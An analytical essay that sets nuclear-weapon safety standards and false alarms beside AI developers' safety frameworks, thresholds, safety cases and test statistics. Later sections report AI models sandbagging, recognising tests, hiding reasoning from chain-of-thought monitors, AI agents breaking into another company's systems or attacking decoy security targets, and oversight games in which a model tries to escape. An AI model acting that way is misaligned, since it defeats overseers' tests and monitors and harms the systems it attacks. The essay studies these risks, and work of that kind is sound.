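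Bethe objected to assigning any probability to igniting the atmosphere, because he considered it "simply impossible". He was right about the physics, but Oppenheimer and Compton had to decide based on what they knew at the time. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. In Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?*, Wiescher said that people in the early test programme "just did not know how reliable their models and assumptions were".

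Few people outside the project had any say in whether to risk igniting the atmosphere. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence that the scientists had raised the danger with civilian leaders in Washington. General Groves, who ran the project, knew of it by the night before the Trinity test, when Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Groves later wrote that this annoyed him. James Conant, a senior science administrator who watched the test, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

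Hitler, by contrast, did hear about the risk of an uncontrolled chain reaction. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that Werner Heisenberg could not say for certain that the reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted". But Germany largely gave up on a bomb for practical reasons, so Hitler's reaction does not show that a head of government stopped a project over the risk.

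After the war, Bethe (1946) reassured the American public by explaining the physics in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Time reported that he had told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". In March 1946 another physicist, Percy Bridgman, wrote to Bethe about a planned underwater test. Bridgman admitted he was no expert in nuclear physics, but he thought the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe would look "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. His letter reached Groves, though it is unclear whether it changed anything.

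### One in a billion and one in a million

The US government eventually set numerical limits on the risk of accidental nuclear explosions for bombs in storage or transport. In 1955 the Army based an acceptable rate on how often natural disasters did comparable damage. It arrived at a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for a hydrogen bomb going off in the United States and 1 in 125 for a smaller atomic bomb. A later military review objected that this method ignored how the public would react.

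Much stricter limits followed in March 1968. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the armed forces with the Atomic Energy Commission, set them out in a letter now known as the Walske criteria. They concern a "premature nuclear detonation" caused by component malfunctions before the weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming. In normal storage and operation, the probability "shall not exceed" 1 in 10^9 "per bomb (warhead) lifetime". In abnormal conditions, such as a burning aircraft or a sinking submarine, the limit is 1 in 10^6 "per warhead exposure or accident". Philipp Bleek, a nonproliferation scholar, described both limits as current in Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?*

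A separate limit covers the chemical explosive around the plutonium. This explosive has to squeeze the plutonium evenly from all sides to produce a full nuclear explosion, but a bullet or a fall might set it off at a single point. A weapon is "one-point safe" if, after a detonation at any one point, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT is no more than one in a million. The chemical explosion can still scatter plutonium, as happened at Thule.

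These limits apply to one weapon or one accident, so the national risk is higher. The United States had about 31,000 nuclear weapons in the late 1960s. If every one had just met the lifetime limit, the chance of at least one accidental detonation in normal conditions would have been about 30 in a million. The official American list counts 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. If each had involved one weapon and a one-in-a-million chance of detonation, the combined risk would have been about 32 in a million.

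The Department of Defense has qualitative standards for launches ordered by mistake or without authority, which the Walske criteria do not cover. These standards require "positive measures" to prevent anyone from deliberately arming or launching a weapon without a proper order, and to prevent inadvertent arming or launching. The department's analysts study accidental launches with fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from a launch to every combination of failures that could cause it.

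Laboratories cannot show by testing alone that a weapon meets these limits. It would take three million simulated accidents without a detonation to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of detonation in an accident is below one in a million. Weaver's *One in a Million Given the Accident* describes how the weapons laboratories instead combine testing, modelling, analysis and design features. The design features matter most because physical barriers such as stronglinks can make a weapon's behaviour predictable even in untested accidents.

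The next step in the argument is to multiply probabilities. If each of two barriers would fail in one accident in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail in one accident in a million. But if a single cause, such as an unexpected kind of fire, defeats both in one accident in 10,000, the true risk is at least a hundred times the limit. Rowan's *A Perfect Record* lists further difficulties, including the shortage of data, failures that nobody has imagined, the subjectivity of the estimates and human error. Nobody can observe the rate directly, so a claim of one in a million depends on how well engineers understand the weapon.

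### What the Drell panel found

By 1990 the criteria were 22 years old, and many American weapons still did not meet them. The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the stockpile. According to *Nuclear weapon safety*, they found that the government would have to modify or retire most of its weapons to meet modern criteria, and that it lacked the data for a credible safety analysis of some weapons.

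Only about half the stockpile had the modern electrical safety system, with its stronglinks and weaklinks. About a quarter used insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident. This explosive is bulkier and heavier for the same explosive effect, and the armed forces had often prioritized range and the number of warheads. On the Trident II submarine missile, for example, warheads with ordinary explosive sat around a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate.

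The panel also found that earlier safety calculations could be misleading because designers had relied on two-dimensional computer models of how an accidental explosion would develop. New three-dimensional models showed that some warheads, which had been in service based on those calculations, had a greater risk of unintended nuclear detonation than previously believed.

The panel recommended fitting the electrical system to every weapon and building all bombs and cruise missiles carried by aircraft with insensitive explosive and fire-resistant cores. The criteria had set a probability limit for designers, but had not made the armed forces withdraw a weapon that nobody could show to be within it.

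### How sure a warning must be

Extra caution may make a stored bomb more expensive or reduce its range. After a missile warning, it can leave a country unable to respond, because the missiles it would launch in reply may be destroyed on the ground. American doctrine, which Shanahan quotes, calls for warning that is "unambiguous, reliable, accurate" and also timely. Officers can usually make a warning less ambiguous by waiting, but this also makes it less timely.

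Around 1980, American officers discussed warnings in a series of increasingly serious conferences. A missile display conference considered unusual sensor readings, a threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. The commander of the air defence headquarters in Colorado rated his confidence that an attack was under way as none, low, medium or high. Public accounts do not give percentages for these ratings.

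High confidence in a missile warning normally requires agreement between satellites and ground radars, a rule called dual phenomenology. A reflection that triggers a false alarm in a satellite's infrared camera is unlikely to trigger one on radar at the same moment. But waiting for the radars takes about a third of a missile's flight time from Russia.

A Senate investigation counted 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats between January 1979 and June 1980. None concerned a real attack. Only four went as far as a threat assessment conference, and two of these were about the American false alarms in the table.

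| Date | What the warning system showed | Cause | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack on the United States | Someone had fed a test scenario into the live computers | Satellites and radars had detected no launches |
| 3 June 1980 | Two submarine missiles, then more than 200, with different numbers at different command posts | A faulty chip, worth 46 cents, corrupted the missile count in messages | The sensors showed nothing and the displays disagreed |
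| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union | Sunlight on high clouds fooled a Soviet satellite | The duty officer distrusted the report, and radars later saw nothing |

In both American cases, the sensors worked correctly, but the computers that passed on their data introduced errors. A second sensor gives little protection if both sensors feed the same faulty computer and officers look only at its screen. The officers discovered the errors by checking the original sensor reports. In the meantime, ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off in 1979, and bomber crews started their engines in 1980.

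The Soviet duty officer in 1983, Stanislav Petrov, had less evidence, because his radars could not yet have detected missiles from America. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. He reported a false alarm to his superiors, although he later said he had never been completely sure. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn of "automation bias", the tendency of people to surrender their judgement to a machine. Petrov resisted it, but another officer might have passed the warning on as genuine.

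The Walske criteria have no equivalent for the risk of nuclear war. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, argues that even a crude estimate of that risk would help. He would accept a 1 in 100 million chance each year that deterrence fails, which is about the chance of an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction. If the chance were 1 per cent a year, a child born today would more likely than not see a nuclear war in their lifetime.

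### "Near certainty" before a drone strike

In May 2013 President Barack Obama adopted one of the strictest verbal standards a government has announced for the use of force. Before a strike outside areas of active hostilities, American forces needed "near certainty" that the intended target was present and that the strike would not kill or injure civilians. Obama called this the highest standard the government could set.

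Neither phrase had a numerical definition. If near certainty means 95 per cent, civilians could be harmed in five of every hundred strikes, or one in a hundred at 99 per cent, without any officer having misjudged the evidence. An outsider who learns of a civilian death therefore cannot tell whether someone broke the rule or the death was one of the failures the rule permits.

People also disagree about the results. In 2016 the US government reported that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities from 2009 to 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 civilians. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit, put the figure for the same period between 380 and 801. The government said it had intelligence that outside groups lacked, while the groups relied on press reports, witnesses and local investigators. The two sides could also disagree about who counted as a combatant. Both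 totals include more than four years of strikes before the rule, so neither isolates its effect. Outside counts of civilian deaths in Pakistan began to fall before 2013.

A strike in January 2015 shows that a confident estimate can be wrong. After hundreds of hours of surveillance, officials believed that a compound near the Afghan-Pakistani border held only members of al-Qaeda. The strike killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. Surveillance had shown no sign of them, but it would not have detected hostages kept indoors, so more hours of it would have raised the officials' confidence without correcting their mistake.

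### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), give a general form to this problem. When a safety report says that a disaster has a probability of one in a million, it means one in a million if the report's reasoning is sound. A decision-maker also has to allow for errors in the theory, in the model built on it or in the arithmetic. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

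P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the figure in the safety report, the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. P(not A) is the chance that the argument is flawed, and P(X|not A) is the chance of disaster if it is. P(X|not A) is usually well below 1, because a flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion.

Suppose that the calculated risk equals the limit attributed to Compton, 3 in a million, that the argument behind it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 1 in 100 if it is. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes almost 3 in a million to the total risk (0.000003 × 0.999), and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 10 in a million (0.01 × 0.001). The total is about 13 in a million, more than four times Compton's limit. A more precise calculation would not help much, since even a calculated risk of zero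 would leave 10 in a million. To bring the total down, the scientists would have to make the argument itself more trustworthy.

The chance of a flaw is hard to estimate, and 1 in 1,000 may be too low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, for which one physicist spoke of a disaster risk below 1 in 10^40. Citing research that found statistical errors in about one in ten articles in two leading journals, it suggests a chance of roughly 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 that the safety assessment was wrong. This is a ceiling on the risk of disaster, which could be far lower. In a closer example, Bethe told Horgan that the 1942 physicists who correctly dismissed the risk of a fire in the air had also thought an atomic bomb might very easily ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen,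 but this turned out to be very difficult.

Ord and his colleagues answer the objection that the formula would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. They reply that with no plausible mechanism for disaster, refusing to drop the pencil is just as likely to cause one as dropping it, so the two risks cancel out. A bomb that heats air to millions of degrees does have a plausible mechanism, so its risk should be calculated. They add that their correction matters even to a reader who is 90 per cent sure that it is mistaken. With the same figures for flaws as before, the correction raises a stated risk of one in a billion to about 10 in a million. That reader should still put the risk at about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure.

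Such probabilities are also hard to estimate when the event has never happened. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the bigger the possible disaster, the smaller the probability that should prompt action, using the loss of *Challenger* as its example. The engineers who warned against that launch had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. They therefore have good reason to use rough probabilities, but that does not make a very small estimate trustworthy.

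### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb code-named Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to *Experiment in Annihilation*, its designers expected a yield of four to six megatons. The actual yield was about 15 megatons.

The designers misjudged the bomb's lithium fuel. About 40 per cent of it was lithium-6, which they knew would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They treated the rest, lithium-7, as almost inert. But the very fast neutrons in a hydrogen bomb also split lithium-7, producing tritium and another neutron. The bomb therefore had far more usable fuel than the designers had modelled. Careful arithmetic could not have revealed the error, because the model left out the lithium-7 reaction.

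LA-602 could have failed in the same way, since it also relied on nuclear reactions that nobody had measured. But it was meant to find out whether a catastrophe was possible, so it assumed more reaction than seemed likely, and later measurements at Oak Ridge widened its safety margin. The Bravo designers were trying to predict the yield, and an unexpected reaction could push it well above their estimate. Exaggerating known dangers would not have protected LA-602 against a kind of burning it had not considered, as the paper acknowledged.

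Planners had not evacuated Rongelap, an atoll to the east, before the test. Fallout reached the people there and on other islands, as well as American servicemen and the 23-man crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One of the crew died that September. *Experiment in Annihilation* puts the number of people contaminated at several hundred. For the remaining tests in the series, the authorities enlarged the danger zone to more than 500,000 square miles.

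## How sure must an AI company be before it trains or releases a model?

The designers of Castle Bravo had a theory that predicted the bomb's yield, so after the test they could find the reaction they had left out. AI developers have no theory that predicts a model's abilities from its training plan, so they train the model and then test it. Most of their rules about confidence concern how to act on the test results.

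### Tests, thresholds and safeguards

A company's safety framework usually starts from a way a model could contribute to mass harm, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. The company sets a capability threshold at the point where such help would become serious, and staff test each new model for the ability. If a model has reached the threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before going further. According to METR, companies aim to draw out a model's full abilities, since testing with a single poorly worded request would underestimate them. Companies typically test during training and both before and after release.

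OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model at the "Critical" threshold could open new ones. OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria, one of which is that it can measure them. It lists several other dangers for further research, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging would undermine the tests for every danger that has a threshold.

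Under this procedure, the company has to be sure that a model below the threshold lacks the ability, and that the safeguards on a model above it will hold. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began studying safety cases, it thought capability tests were enough for the models of the time, because those models lacked the abilities needed for disasters such as an irreversible loss of human control. It expected more capable models to need different evidence.

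### Proving danger and failing to rule it out

When tests are inconclusive, a company can carry on as before until someone proves that the model is dangerous, or it can strengthen its safeguards until someone rules the danger out. Under the first policy, the company gains from testing badly, because a weak test won't prove that the model is dangerous. The second gives it a financial reason to test well, because it has to keep paying for the stronger safeguards until the danger is ruled out.

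Anthropic chose the more cautious course in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the third level of protection in its framework. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In one trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model's help as others did with only the internet. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model. It described the new measures as precautionary and provisional, and they included filters against dangerous conversations about CBRN weapons and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

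OpenAI did much the same with Astra. After a few days of preliminary tests, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, gives two ways for a model to reach this threshold. The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that the company would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards.

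By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code on web pages. During that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running the browser. OpenAI then designated the model Critical. It had started tightening security more than three weeks earlier, while it was still unsure.

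Konopinski and his colleagues also assumed the worst where they lacked knowledge, but they still concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. After Anthropic and OpenAI assumed the worst about their models, they still had to determine whether their safeguards would work.

OpenAI judged Astra partly by its refusal rate. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 therefore got past the model's training, and OpenAI relied on separate filters and monitoring to catch these. If they caught 95 per cent of them, about one in 235 of all requests would succeed. The share would be higher if the same trick could fool both layers.

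### What "very low" risk means

Anthropic usually states its conclusions in words rather than numbers. In February 2026 it published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' work, and rated the risk of a resulting catastrophe "very low but not negligible". That spring it judged the corresponding risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, but higher than for earlier models. It did not say how much higher. The risk could have risen from one in a million to one in 100,000, or from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Some people would call all four figures very low, so the phrase is as hard to check against events as Obama's "near certainty".

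The reports are more useful than their labels because Anthropic describes how a model might cause a disaster and explains why it thinks each route is unlikely, so readers can dispute its reasons. OpenAI's general rule gives readers less to dispute. The company promises to slow or stop when going ahead "would pose an unacceptable safety risk", but doesn't specify what risk it would accept.

None of the leading companies' frameworks sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. xAI's 2025 framework came closest to a numerical rule. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of forbidden questions, chiefly about biological and chemical weapons, and was dishonest less than half the time on a standard test of lying. These limits are easy to check, but they measure behaviour on a test, and xAI did not show how the share of forbidden questions a model answers relates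 to the chance of an attack.

Executives have been more willing to give numbers for AI as a whole. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. That forecast covers every developer and many years, so the risk from one of his company's models could still be very low. But if the risk came equally from 100 future models, each would carry a risk of about 0.3 per cent, nearly a thousand times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton.

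### How a safety case works

A safety case is one way for a company to make its reasoning explicit enough for others to challenge. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for a chatbot that anyone with a free online account can use. The sketch begins with the claim that, in this setting, the chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in 10 million per year. The figure is only illustrative.

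The developer then argues for the claim. The simplest argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. To support this, the developer identifies the particular abilities the model would need and argues that it has none of them. For a more capable model, the developer would have to argue that safeguards will contain it or that it will not use its abilities to do harm.

Each part of the argument needs evidence, such as test results, consultations with experts, and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. The developer must also state the conditions under which the argument holds. People often find ways to make a model more capable after its release, so the sketch includes a margin for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools. Once the improvement exceeds that margin, the developer must write a new case.

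The last step is a challenge by a reviewer, ideally from outside the company, who starts by assuming the system is unsafe and looks for gaps. The reviewer can also question the company's framework. Even a developer that has followed its own rules exactly has to explain why a model below its thresholds is safe enough.

Armed forces have learned that a safety case is worth little without that challenge. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that preparing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was already safe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this kind of criticism and say there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though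 most practitioners consider them effective.

Making a safety case is harder for AI developers than it was for the Nimrod's engineers, who could trace every pipe in the aircraft. In sketches published in 2024, Anthropic suggested that a safety case should ideally end with an upper limit on the probability that training or releasing a system would cause a catastrophe. It thought a mathematical guarantee was probably impossible and that a full case could run to hundreds of pages. Feakins and colleagues find significant limitations in AI alignment researchers' work on safety cases so far.

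On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because models show new behaviour at each level of ability. The technical measures include checking training data for tasks that reward cheating, isolating the model from outside systems, and using monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

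Other measures are closer to the challenge step. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists written dissents, a record of remaining risks, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The dissents are pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. Mowshowitz thinks the plan would put the field "miles ahead" of where it is now, but doubts that it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

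By 18 November, OpenAI had written that it had introduced safety cases and that a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgements, so this second check appears to be optional.

### Proposals for numerical limits

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, examines what it would take to replace verbal limits with numerical ones. It distinguishes capability thresholds, which limit a model's abilities, from risk thresholds, which limit risk itself. A risk threshold might state, for example, that a model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a given number of percentage points. Risk thresholds address what people care about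 directly, whereas capability thresholds are only a proxy for it.

Nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model reliably, so "Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends a compromise. Companies would decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would create that much risk, and use those capabilities as the thresholds for everyday decisions. Each capability threshold would then have a stated reason behind it. The paper also says regulators have a better claim than companies to choose the acceptable level of risk.

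The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the code must define measurable levels of risk, decide in advance which of them it would accept, and leave a safety margin for error in its tests. The code does not specify which levels are acceptable. The levels must refer to the model's abilities, and the company may express its estimate of the risk in numbers or in words.

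InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that, at the end of November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a limit. OpenAI favours using perplexity, combined with other tests, to set the limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower score is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely continuations.

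Perplexity falls fairly smoothly as models improve, so it could give a regulator some warning. But it measures ability, and a limit on it would not establish how much risk is acceptable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that scores are difficult to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, and InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot verify them.

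### What 10,000 clean tests show

If a regulator did set a limit on how often a model may misbehave, a company could try to show by testing that its model is within it. Suppose that the model fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

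(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that customers gave 10 million similar tasks a day would fail 3,000 times a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about 3 million trials without a failure, which is also the number of simulated accidents the weapons laboratories would need. A single failure in those 3 million trials would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 1.6 in a million.

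OpenAI's tests of Astra show why the number of tests matters. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a simulation with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security system instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. This is strong evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, but much weaker evidence that it would almost never attack. If OpenAI had run 300 such tests and seen no attacks, for example, a true rate of 1 in 100 would still be plausible.

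OpenAI also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal coding work. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra drew roughly half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Even if 54,000 independent tasks had produced no serious misbehaviour, that would have shown only that the rate was below about 1 in 18,000.

Trials are often not independent. If a company runs 100 scenarios 100 times each, it has 10,000 trials but may have evidence about only 100 situations. In the worst case, where a model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the upper limit is about 3 per cent.

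The trials must also resemble real use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when the company let some staff use a new model that could work on a problem for a long time, it saw failures that its earlier tests had missed. A model that keeps working has more opportunities to do something unwanted, so short tests reveal little about how it will behave. OpenAI concluded that tests should match the mix and length of the tasks people actually give a model. It built new tests from the failures it had seen, so the tests improved only after the model had failed in use.

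### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models can sometimes tell a test from real use, and OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioral tests. Heating a warhead in a furnace to simulate an aircraft fire doesn't raise this problem, because a warhead can't detect that it is being tested.

Suppose a model always behaves well when it detects a test, and it detects 99 tests in 100. Of 10,000 runs without a failure, only about 100 show how it behaves when it does not detect a test. The upper limit on its failure rate is then about 3 in 100 instead of 3 in 10,000. The company would also have to know which 100 runs to count. If the model detected every test, the runs would set no upper limit on its failure rate outside tests.

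Developers can make tests more realistic and watch for signs that a model recognises them as tests. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress. Researchers look for such signs in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI also advises against letting the automated graders used in training see this reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide reasoning that looks harmful.

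This source of evidence has become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it had instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they show that the model can hide what it is doing, but not that it does so without being instructed to. OpenAI also reports that Astra was otherwise less likely than its predecessor to break security rules.

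### Oversight games and the Compton constant

People cannot read everything that frontier models write, so companies increasingly use other AI models to monitor them. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They point out that other industries have numerical safety standards. American nuclear reactors, for instance, must have less than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

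They set models against each other in four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. They rated the players with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player 400 points behind the opponent can expect to win about one game in 11. They scored each model separately as Guard and as Houdini, and compared these scores with its general ability, as measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

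| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success against a model 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two persuasive debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group of six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that a model has put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

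The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a game favours the overseer enough to give it an even chance against a model 400 points above it. Checking that model directly then succeeds 50 per cent of the time. If scores in the game rise in step with general ability, putting one model in between means that each check succeeds 76 per cent of the time and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With two models in between, each of the three checks succeeds 82 per cent of the time, but all three succeed only 56 per cent of the time, so adding the second model slightly lowers the chance of success.

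These percentages apply to the games, and a company's real safeguards could do better or worse. They could do better because the hidden flaws in Backdoor Code were often obvious to a human reader, and a model that simulates an escape may be unable to carry one out. They could do worse because the debate game assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, and advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. Engels and colleagues also found that the result depends heavily on the task. In the debates, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters gained almost nothing, so a company might be able to choose forms of oversight that favour the overseer.

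Max Tegmark, one of the four researchers, wants companies to go further and calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humanity loses control of very powerful AI. His own estimate, for a race to build AGI, is above 90 per cent. Even in the game where the overseer does best, it fails 48 per cent of the time, but the games alone do not establish his figure, which also depends on a judgement about how they relate to the real world. His proposal would still have some value if companies published their calculations, because others could then check the assumptions, which they could not do with a bare number like Buck's three in a million.

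The September 2026 Homeland Security Newswire essay *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns against using the size of a possible disaster as a substitute for its probability. When the possible disaster is human extinction, almost any sacrifice to prevent it looks tolerable. The essay praises the Manhattan Project's physicists for investigating whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere until they had enough evidence to decide. AI companies cannot yet follow that example, because nobody can calculate a safety factor for whether a model will stay under control, like the one LA-602 gives for atmospheric ignition.

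### Have AI companies lowered the standard?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, object to companies deciding how much risk is acceptable. Their 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, begins with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who became a pioneer of risk analysis. Starr separated measuring a risk from deciding how much of it to accept, and he thought the technologist's role in a democracy ended with the measurement. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, equal to the risks of ordinary life, and a design target of about a hundredth of the smallest natural risk that everyone faces.

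Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now decide how much risk is acceptable, as well as measuring it. They say the companies cite a race with China and speculative risks of extinction to justify accepting more danger from their products. They use the term "safety revisionism" for the companies' practice of borrowing terms from safety engineering and weakening them. Engineers call a system safe if it does not harm its surroundings, but AI developers often use "safety" to mean alignment or how capable a model is. Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with military uses of AI, but their argument also applies to ordinary development. OpenAI's training guidelines give it some support, since the company uses the term "safety case" while admitting that its version will struggle to be as rigorous as the engineering original.

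Their historical account is less convincing for nuclear weapons. They write that American safety thresholds came largely from broad democratic deliberation, but the Walske criteria came from a committee chairman's letter. Many weapons still fell short of those criteria 22 years later, so setting a threshold does not ensure that it is met. The criteria did, however, give the Drell panel a standard for assessing the stockpile.

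The main reply is that nobody yet knows enough to apply thresholds like Starr's. An engineer can list a reactor's pumps and valves, look up how often each fails and combine the rates in a fault tree. Researchers have no agreed list of the failures that would lead from a language model to a catastrophe, let alone their rates. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, expects that a mature understanding could easily take decades. He recommends that companies adopt rough commitments early and keep improving them, much as they do with products. Critics, in his view, should pay less attention to the lack of rigour than to how often companies revise their rules and whether they resolve the open questions. (Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.)

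Karnofsky explains well why a company cannot show that the risk is below one in 10 million. That does not justify going ahead, and under the usual rule for safety cases, a system counts as unsafe until someone shows otherwise. His method also depends on revisions that make the rules stricter or better founded, but Anthropic weakened its rules when it revised its promise to define a fourth level of safeguards.

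## Have AI companies accepted costly delays for safety?

A company that cannot show that a model is safe can still hold it back, but how much it gives up by doing so varies. Stopping before an accident is stronger evidence that a company will sacrifice something for safety than stopping afterward, since few managers would keep running equipment that had just failed in public. A company can also give up less by pausing one kind of training while continuing others, or by withholding a model from customers while its own staff use it every day. The length of a delay means little unless compared with the lead that the company might lose.

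A delay can lose a company revenue, computing power or staff time. Usually only the company knows how much it lost, so an announcement is stronger evidence if an outsider has confirmed it. The conditions for resuming work also matter, because a company that restarts on a set date may have fixed nothing. After the loss of *Thresher*, the US Navy limited how deep each submarine could dive until that boat had passed an independent recertification.

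### GPT-2, the first Claude and the pause letter

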